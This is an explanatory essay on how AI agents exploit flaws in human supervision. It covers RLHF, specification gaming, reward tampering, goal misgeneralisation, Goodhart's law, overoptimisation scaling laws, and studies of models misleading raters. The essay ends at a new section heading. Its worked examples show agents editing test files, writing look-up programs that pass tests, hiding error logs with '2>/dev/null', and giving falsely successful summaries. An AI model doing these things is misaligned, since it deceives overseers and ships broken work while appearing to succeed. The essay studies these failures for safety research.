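# How AI agents exploit errors in human supervision, and whether inferring which claims to trust can prevent it

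## What does it mean to train an agent on imperfect human supervision?

Developers train most modern AI systems partly on human judgement. People pick the better of two chatbot answers, or write the tests that a program has to pass, and training adjusts the system to score higher. *Supervision* means any such signal, including the output of a second model that predicts what people would say. Supervisors make mistakes, and the training procedure has no other information about what they meant. It therefore reinforces work that scores well because a supervisor overlooked something as much as work that scores well because it is good.

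AI safety researchers study when training on imperfect human supervision leads a system to exploit its supervisors' mistakes, and how to prevent this. Some proposals improve the supervision or limit how hard the system optimises. Others change the task so that the system estimates the probability that a human claim is true instead of maximising human approval.

### From ratings to a reward

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and acts in them to achieve a goal. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation, and in modern systems a neural network computes it. *Reinforcement learning* finds a policy by trial and error: the agent acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely next time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the loop with a thermostat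 that has to hold a room at 70°F. It reads the temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the heater at random. Over many rounds it settles on something like "on below 70, off above", although nobody gave it that rule. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

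Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

which is the reward r for each situation s and action a, added up over the time steps t, with a factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The thermostat's reward takes one line to write. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that line. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, mention cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and they proposed to learn the reward from people instead. Their method runs three processes side by side. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning improves its policy against the current estimate of the reward. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, one or two seconds long, and indicates which is better. A second neural network, the *reward model*, adjusts its estimates until they predict those choices. An old formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model,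 links estimate and choice:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the total estimated rewards of the two clips. If the totals are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one clip leads by 2 points, its chance is 88%. A gap in chess ratings predicts who will win in much the same way. Contractors took three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and about an hour of feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

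Chatbot developers adopted this method, with a language model as the agent and a whole answer as its action. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started. For mathematics and programming, developers also use automatic checks, such as a set of tests, in place of a reward model. Either way, the agent trains on a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *intended objective*, which is what the designers want the agent to achieve, whether or not they can write it down. Lambert warns that even a nearly perfect reward model gives scores that at best correlate with how well the system serves its users. A *supervision error* is the difference between the score a behaviour receives and the score it would deserve under the intended objective.

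### How a score goes wrong

Suppose a company trains a coding agent to write small programs for its customers, such as a program that calculates delivery dates for orders. The agent's score combines two signals. Automated tests run the program on fixed inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A human rater then reads only the agent's summary of what it did and grades it. The company wants programs that work, but the score can fail to reflect that in several ways.

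A tired rater sometimes clicks the wrong mark, which is an example of *random noise*. Christiano and colleagues' model assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people occasionally slip even when one clip is far better than the other. These errors affect good and bad programs alike, so they mostly average out over many ratings and don't favor any style of programming. Picking the single top score out of many is riskier, because a lucky error can push a score to the top.

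*Systematic bias* does not average out across tasks. If the rater tends to mark long, confident summaries higher, the agent can raise its score on every task by padding. Lambert lists several such biases in human ratings, including preferences for long answers, answers that flatter the user, and answers that merely begin well. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and feedback from AI judges as biased with little noise. An AI judgement costs less than a cent and a human one a dollar or more, so developers have a strong incentive to switch. Switching replaces errors that cancel out with errors that an agent can learn to exploit.

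A careful and unbiased rater can still lack the knowledge to judge. Suppose the summary states openly that the program ignores public holidays abroad, but the rater does not realise that this will put some deliveries on the wrong day. Learning from ratings only works where people can recognise good work that they could not produce themselves, and raters with *missing knowledge* cannot do this.

Other raters know enough to judge the work but can't see all of it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp from the rater's angle. The coding agent's rater has an *incomplete view* by design, so a bug that the summary leaves out cannot lower the mark. Automatic checks have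 the same weakness, since they cover only what somebody thought to check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

A correct judgement can also be recorded wrongly. A score passes from the tests or the rater's screen to the training procedure, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that on the way it is stored as a number in a computer's memory. If faulty logging software records failed tests as passed, or the agent itself overwrites the results file, the company has a *corrupted scoring channel*.

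Hiring more raters reduces the noise in the ratings. It does little about a bias that raters share, and nothing about ignorance or a restricted view unless the new raters know more or can see more. It also doesn't help if the channel that carries the ratings is corrupted, because the added ratings will be garbled too, even if they are honest.

### Under-specified and mis-specified tasks

Some faults are in the design of the task rather than in anyone's judgement of a particular piece of work. A task is *mis-specified* if its training signal rewards something the designers do not want. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

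A task is *under-specified* if its instructions and training signal fit several objectives that call for different behavior in new situations. Suppose all the customers in the coding agent's training are American and want the month written before the day. An agent that always puts the month first and an agent that follows the customer's own convention behave identically in training, and both deserve the full marks they get. But if a French customer wants the day first, only the second agent will write the date correctly.

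A careful review would find an error in the Lego scores, which gave full marks for a flipped block, but none in the scores from the American customers, which were all correct. Real tasks often have both faults, and the terms for them overlap. Bengio and colleagues use "goal misspecification" both for goals with several possible readings and for goals that are plainly wrong.

### Gaming, tampering and hacking

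*Specification gaming* means earning a high score through unintended behaviour without tampering with the scoring process. The AI company Anthropic describes it as satisfying the letter of the training but not necessarily its spirit. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases by 2020, including a boat in a racing game that circled to hit the same point-giving blocks repeatedly instead of completing the course. The coding agent games its specification if it finds out the tests' fixed inputs and writes a program that looks up the expected answer to each. The tests still run as designed, and the program's answers do match the expected ones.

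*Reward tampering* is earning a high score by changing the process that produces, carries or stores the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways an agent can do this. It can alter the reward function, which includes both the code that computes the reward and the feedback that trains that code. The coding agent would be doing this if it edited the test file so that every test passes. An agent can also alter the information that the reward function receives about the world, for example by pointing the tests at a borrowed program that works while delivering a broken one to the customer.

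A practical way to tell gaming from tampering is to score the delivered work again with an untouched copy of the scoring process. The look-up program still passes, but the program that relied on edited tests fails. A summary that falsely reports success is harder to classify. A second rater would read the same summary and give the same high mark, so this test counts it as gaming. Yet the summary also distorts what the rater knows about the program, which comes close to what Everitt and colleagues mean by altering the inputs. Gaming and tampering are hard to separate wherever a person is part of the scoring process. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about a hypothetical traffic system that raises its users' satisfaction by changing what they want, nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

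*Reward hacking* is most useful as an umbrella term for gaming and tampering, but usage varies. Bengio and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, and tampering as something further. They compare gaming to a corporation finding loopholes in the law, and tampering to a corporation trying to influence the legal process itself. Krakovna and colleagues count tampering among the problems to solve within specification gaming, whereas Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of tampering. Wang and colleagues list both terms as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, but also cite a stricter formal definition, on which hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy worsens performance on the true objective. A reader has to check which meaning a paper uses, because evidence that a model exploits loopholes is not yet evidence that it will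 rewrite the code that scores it.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* needs a separate name because it can happen even when every score in training is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level as competently as before. It had learned to move right, which earned exactly the same reward in training as getting the coin and appears to be easier to learn.

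Success rates can hide this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent still got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent's behaviour at the end of a level is more revealing, because it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues reduced this failure by placing the coin at random locations in just 2% of the training levels, which made the agent go for the coin far more reliably. This fix requires the designers to know which two goals their training has failed to separate, which is easy in a game with one coin.

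Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same thing without reinforcement learning. They gave a language model ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with two unknown quantities, in which the model asks the user for the missing values before answering. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model responded with "What's 6?" They use the term "goal misgeneralization" only for systems that keep their abilities but use them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck in unfamiliar surroundings has failed in a different and usually less harmful way.

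The coding agent could also fail in this way. Suppose the tests in its training were always correct, so making them pass always meant making the program right. A customer then gives it a working program with outdated tests, and it breaks the program to make them pass. No supervisor made a mistake, and scoring the same training tasks more carefully would not have prevented the failure. Bengio and colleagues class reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent comes to pursue the reward itself, and they argue that this is the optimal policy for a capable enough agent.

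### Inferring what nobody observes

The coding agent's score does not record whether the customer's program really works. This is a *latent variable*, which we cannot observe directly and must infer from what we do observe. Christiano and colleagues already describe the learned reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments", but their model infers what the rater approves of, and the rater may be wrong.

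A *Bayesian posterior* is the set of probabilities that results from updating a starting set of beliefs on data. Suppose 60% of the agent's programs work, and the agent reports success in its summaries for all of those and for half of the broken ones. A report of success then raises the probability that a program works from 60% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%. If the agent always reported success, the probability would stay at 60%, and the rater would learn nothing from the summary.

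## Why does optimising a flawed score find its flaws?

Suppose the company's coding agent writes 100 versions of the delivery program, and the company ships the one that scores highest. Engineers call this *best-of-n sampling*. It is the simplest way to optimise a score, because it selects among the agent's outputs without changing the agent. That also makes it easy to calculate what happens to the errors in the score.

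### The best of a hundred

Each program has a true quality Q and a score S = Q + E, where E is the supervision error. We assume Q and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the error is pure noise, like a tired rater's mistakes.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winning program has an expected score of 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that score on average, about 1.77. A company that could see quality directly would have found a program with a quality of 2.51 on average.

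The noise averages zero over all 100 programs, but the winner's noise tends to be positive, because positive noise makes a program more likely to win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With normal noise and averages of zero, the expected quality of a program with score s is

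E[Q | S = s] = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the example the fraction is one half. If better raters cut the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, it rises to 1 / 1.25 = 80%. It is never negative, so a higher score always means a higher expected quality. Noise of this kind makes the company overrate its program and wastes part of the search, but searching more still helps. Going from 100 programs to 10,000 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.72.

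### One answer in a thousand

Now suppose one program in 1,000 exploits the tests by looking up the expected answers, and that this always earns the highest score. The chance that at least one of n programs does this, and is therefore selected, is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Suppose also that such a program is of average quality, which is 0 on this scale.

| Programs written | Winner's expected quality, noise only | Chance that the exploit wins | Winner's expected quality, noise and exploit |
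|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 2.60 | 99% | 0.02 |

With the exploit, the winner's quality peaks at about 1.6 when the company searches between 100 and 200 programs, then drops almost to zero as it searches more. A company that tested its scoring on ten programs at a time would probably notice nothing wrong, because the score is a decent guide to ordinary programs and stops being one only when the company searches through enough programs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which a proxy can track the true reward under ordinary behaviour but lose that correlation once an agent optimises it.

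Reinforcement learning can reach an exploit faster, because it changes what the agent writes. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds that a program contains the exploit. An exploit that starts in 1 program in 1,000 will appear in about half of them after ten rounds. One that starts in 1 in a million needs about ten more rounds, although the agent must produce it by chance before training can reinforce it. Many exploits are also easy to produce. Wang and colleagues point out that training moves first towards superficial features such as length and deferential formatting, because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

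### The four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

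- *Regressional*: choosing a high score also means choosing a large error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the case of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: strong selection leads to situations where the measure and the goal no longer go together. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking the damage.
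- *Causal*: acting on the measure leaves the goal where it was. A teacher who changes the marks in the register has not taught anyone anything.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other goals takes advantage of the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The 100 noisy programs are a regressional case. The look-up program is an extremal case if the agent finds it by accident, because strong selection has then turned up a rare program for which passing the tests is no evidence that it works. If the agent works out how the tests operate and deliberately targets them, the case is adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the forms to occur together, and an adversary can exploit any of the other three.

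*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional form the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. A company that knows how noisy its scores are can shrink each one by the fraction above. If every score is equally noisy, the same program still wins, but the company no longer overrates it. If some raters are noisier than others, the correction can change the winner. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because ratings of ordinary programs contain little information about extraordinary ones.

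The damage also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. If the tail is long, meaning that huge errors are much more common than on a bell curve, optimising the measure can work against the goal. The paper calls this harmful case a *strong* Goodhart's law, and uses *weak* for the case where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal.

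### Rewards that leave something out

A look-up program is an unusual case. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more ordinary flaw, a reward that omits some of the things people care about. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point an agent can only raise one by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent's reward rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest, and the agent keeps increasing its reward until it can't increase it any further.

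Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is hard to measure.

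At first this works. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the two rewarded attributes, all four reach 5, and the total value rises to 20, the best possible. But the reward, now 10, can still go up. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two. The reward and the total value are then both 14.1, which is the highest the reward can go but less total value than at the start.

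The first theorem states that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Otherwise, the agent could still gain reward by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, so the process would not have settled.

Under the second theorem, this is ruinous if, for any level of utility u, the set of achievable states with at least that much utility is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u, however low, and any omitted attribute, there is a floor on that attribute low enough that full optimisation drives utility down to u or below. The condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete reward lets the agent optimise fully and still return to an acceptable level of utility again and again. Diminishing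 returns typically explain why the condition holds, since losing the last units of well-being hurts people more than yet more revenue helps them.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the reward never changes, the agent optimises it fully, and the omitted attributes compete with the rewarded ones. The loss is unlimited only if the floors are low enough, and in the example a floor of zero caps it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the agent avoids this harm if it leaves the omitted attributes as they are, or if people revise the reward often enough and the agent wastes no resources. A learned reward model will also seldom give an attribute exactly zero weight unless the raters cannot see it, as with a bug that the coding agent's summary leaves out.

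### Can a proxy be unhackable?

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that is incomplete but safe, so that improving it never makes things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when such a reward exists. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) for the same under the true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′, among those the agent could adopt, such that

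J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and worsens the true reward. If no two policies meet this condition, the proxy and true reward are an *unhackable* pair.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse, so the pair is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Any two options this proxy ranks differently are then at least 1 point apart, so the kitchen's missing point can't reverse their order.

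That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and averages 0.5 points on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 40% of days, and averages 0.4 points on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

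Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can adopt any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must be either *trivial*, rating all policies the same, or *equivalent* to the true reward, ranking all policies in the same order. The proof assumes that the true reward is not itself trivial. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. If the agent has only a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. Language models choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so the result that includes random policies fits them better.

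This finding is weaker than it may sound. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if the difference between them is tiny or training would never lead from one to the other. The definition also counts policies that are excellent for people but score badly on the proxy, which are not dangerous. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they stress that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem rules out a guarantee of safety for nearly every proxy, but does not establish how often or how soon hacking happens.

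### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this in 2022 on models of the GPT-3 generation. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

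They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence*, which expresses how far the probabilities of the answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, about 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With d for its square root, the gold score R followed two simple curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

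Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where all the benefit of optimising has gone. The second also rises and then falls, but does both more slowly as KL divergence increases. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

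Under the rule for expected quality, independent normal noise could not have caused the downturn. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the downturn came later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise sooner than one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring, but the researchers tested only these two sizes. They also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Because the experiment treated the gold model's scores as the truth, it could not detect cases where human labels differ from what people want.

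*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the most thorough update on how much more data helps. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score reached before the downturn grew roughly as √(log M). Taken at face value, this means that doubling the achievable gain would require raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost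 as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse in every setting.

Aouad and colleagues also derive the law from a model of picking the best of many normally distributed rewards using limited comparisons. In that model, the safe amount of optimisation, measured in KL divergence, grows only with log M. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a related model in which an agent that optimises over a very large space of outcomes causes catastrophic results with high probability.

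Fresh comparisons help more than their number suggests, because they can cover the unusual answers that optimisation has produced. Gao and colleagues predicted that retraining the reward model k times during optimisation would add βd log k to the final score. This gain comes entirely from the β term, so repeated retraining would not reduce the ordinary noise. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining on small models, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased over the rounds, and keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked best. For most methods the gains tapered off after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained in every design.

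Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-n sampling and similar methods, true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement.

Recent experiments show several of these patterns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the familiar rise and fall for best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), models trained on a reward model that grades each step of their reasoning reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated, which fits the weak form of Goodhart's law. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found the strong form in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35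 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from correct to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to correct. The model's answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

By step 45, the legal model's KL divergence from its starting point was only about 0.007, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues had already cautioned against using KL divergence to compare different methods, since a small change in the right direction can alter behaviour a great deal. Penalties that keep a model close to its original version may therefore still allow large changes in behaviour.

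### When the argument fails

An error in the score does no harm if it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the proxy scores every answer too high by the same amount and best-of-n sampling still picks the best answer.

If no score is off by more than δ, the winner's quality is at most 2δ below the best available, however many answers the company compares. This is because the winner scored at least as high as the truly best answer, whose score is at most δ too low, and the winner's own score is at most δ too high. The guarantee requires a bound on the error in the score of every answer the agent could produce. A reward model's average error on ordinary answers does not provide that bound, and in the worked example a single kind of program in 1,000 was enough to break the guarantee.

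Weak optimisation is also fairly safe. When the company chooses among only ten programs, it picks the exploit 1% of the time, and even with random error in the scores it gets a better program than it would without choosing. However, it gives up the gains of a longer search.

Finally, the agent has to be able to find the exploit and carry it out. If the coding agent can't see or guess the tests' fixed inputs, it can't write the look-up program, however high that program would score. But the agent also has to find the intended behaviour in order to learn it, and sometimes the exploit is easier to find. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games. Training raised the reward the models received but didn't improve a hidden reward that measured what the designers wanted. The models were competent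 enough from the start to settle on a rewarding strategy before trying the safer one.

An exploit's rarity in an agent's ordinary output is also a poor guide to how soon a more capable agent will find it. The figure of 1 in 1,000 applies only if the agent finds the look-up program by chance. An agent that can read the test file, or predict what its rater will overlook, may write that program on the first attempt.

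## What does an agent learn when its supervisor can be misled?

Raters score an agent on what they believe it did, and they seldom see everything it does in a long task. If the agent's choices affect what they see, it can raise its score by changing their beliefs without improving its work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training on human comparisons teaches such an agent.

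### The empty log

Suppose the company's coding agent also installs software on customers' machines, and half of its installations work. A working installation is worth 1 point and a failed one 0. The rater cannot inspect the machine and sees only a log of messages. The rater can tell from a full log whether the installation worked, so the rater scores each installation correctly and the average score is 0.5.

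Now the agent adds a short instruction that discards all the messages, so the log is always empty. The rater knows from other software that failures usually produce error messages, and believes there is a 0.8 probability that an installation with an empty log worked, so each installation gets 0.8 points. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although still only half of the installations work.

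The gain depends on the rater's false belief that four in five is the right figure for an agent that empties every log, though it may be about right for software in general. A rater who knew the agent's policy would learn nothing from an empty log and would give 0.5, the same average as with full logs. That rater still couldn't tell which installations failed, but would score failures too high and successes too low by the same amount, so the errors would cancel.

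Lang and colleagues show that, in general, every policy's average score equals its true value if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour and reasons about it as a perfect Bayesian. They call this case unrealistic. One reason is that training keeps changing the policy, so whatever a rater has learned about the agent comes from earlier versions.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

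Write G(s) for the true total reward of a course of events s, and G_obs(s) for the total that the rater expects after seeing only part of it. Averaging these over everything a policy π does gives its true value J(π) and its apparent value J_obs(π). Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, so training maximises apparent value. The rater can be wrong in two directions:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

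underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

When the logs are empty, the rater overestimates each failure by 0.8 and underestimates each success by 0.2. Failures and successes each happen half the time, so the overestimate averages 0.4 and the underestimate averages 0.1, and the agent gains the difference of 0.3.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, such as the one that is truly best.

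- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation than the reference and a higher apparent value. The agent that empties its logs does this.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation than the reference and a lower true value. The agent corrects the rater's doubts, but at too high a price.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan the next week. Spending the full hour on the details of last week's work would leave the advisor better informed about it, but there would be no time to plan.

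The coding agent can fail in the same way. Suppose its installations always work and normally leave an empty log, but a sceptical rater gives an empty log only 0.6. The agent can print a long log that proves it succeeded, but reading that log wastes time worth 0.1 points. The agent's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while its true value falls from 1 to 0.9. Greater suspicion therefore protects the company from empty logs but encourages the agent to waste the reader's time.

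The main theorem compares a policy that is truly best, but does not have the highest apparent value, with a policy that has the highest apparent value but is not truly best. The second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first. This follows from the fact that for any policy,

J_obs = J + (average E⁺) − (average E⁻)

The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation. In the empty-log example, hiding the messages does not reduce the true value, so both policies are equally good and the theorem does not apply, even though the behaviour fits the definition of deceptive inflation. If hidden messages also make faults harder to repair, and this takes 0.1 points off each installation, the true value falls to 0.4 while the score stays at 0.8, and the theorem applies.

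Lang and colleagues tested the idea on small simulated agents. One had to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, and could add "2>/dev/null" to a command to discard its error messages. If the log didn't mention CUDA, the simulated rater couldn't tell whether the agent had skipped the installation or hidden a failure. The agent learned to hide failures when the rater was too trusting, and stopped hiding them at exactly the level of rater suspicion the theory predicted. In a second test, where the agent could choose to produce an overlong log, the theory's predictions were correct in all but four settings.

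The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the rater chooses between those observations by expected reward, with some random noise. Lang and colleagues consider this an optimistic picture of human raters. They also leave out agents that directly tell the rater what happened, as the coding agent does in its summaries. Such reports should give an agent even more influence. But the theorem gives no minimum size for the loss. Overestimation also isn't necessarily a sign of bad behaviour, since in one of their examples the truly best policy looks better than it is.

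### More convincing, no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, who could consult the story, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests.

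For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers and one trained on judgements of this task. For programming, the model being trained was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests. In all three set-ups, training changed the raters' judgements but barely changed correctness.

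| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests, and wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote.

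Later work casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in the training code. The code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained, and it did not show the reward model the story at all. As a result, training could not teach the model to answer correctly or penalise it for wrong answers. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the model they trained chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

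Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text explains why the model did not learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain all of the original result. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

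*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argued that many developers cut long texts to save computing power, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitates raters who don't have time to check the story. Both points have some merit, but a developer who wants right answers would not normally train a model on questions it can't answer. Wen and colleagues' study is good evidence that models learn to persuade when they have no way to be correct, but weak evidence that they do so in well-run training.

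### Targeting the users who can be misled

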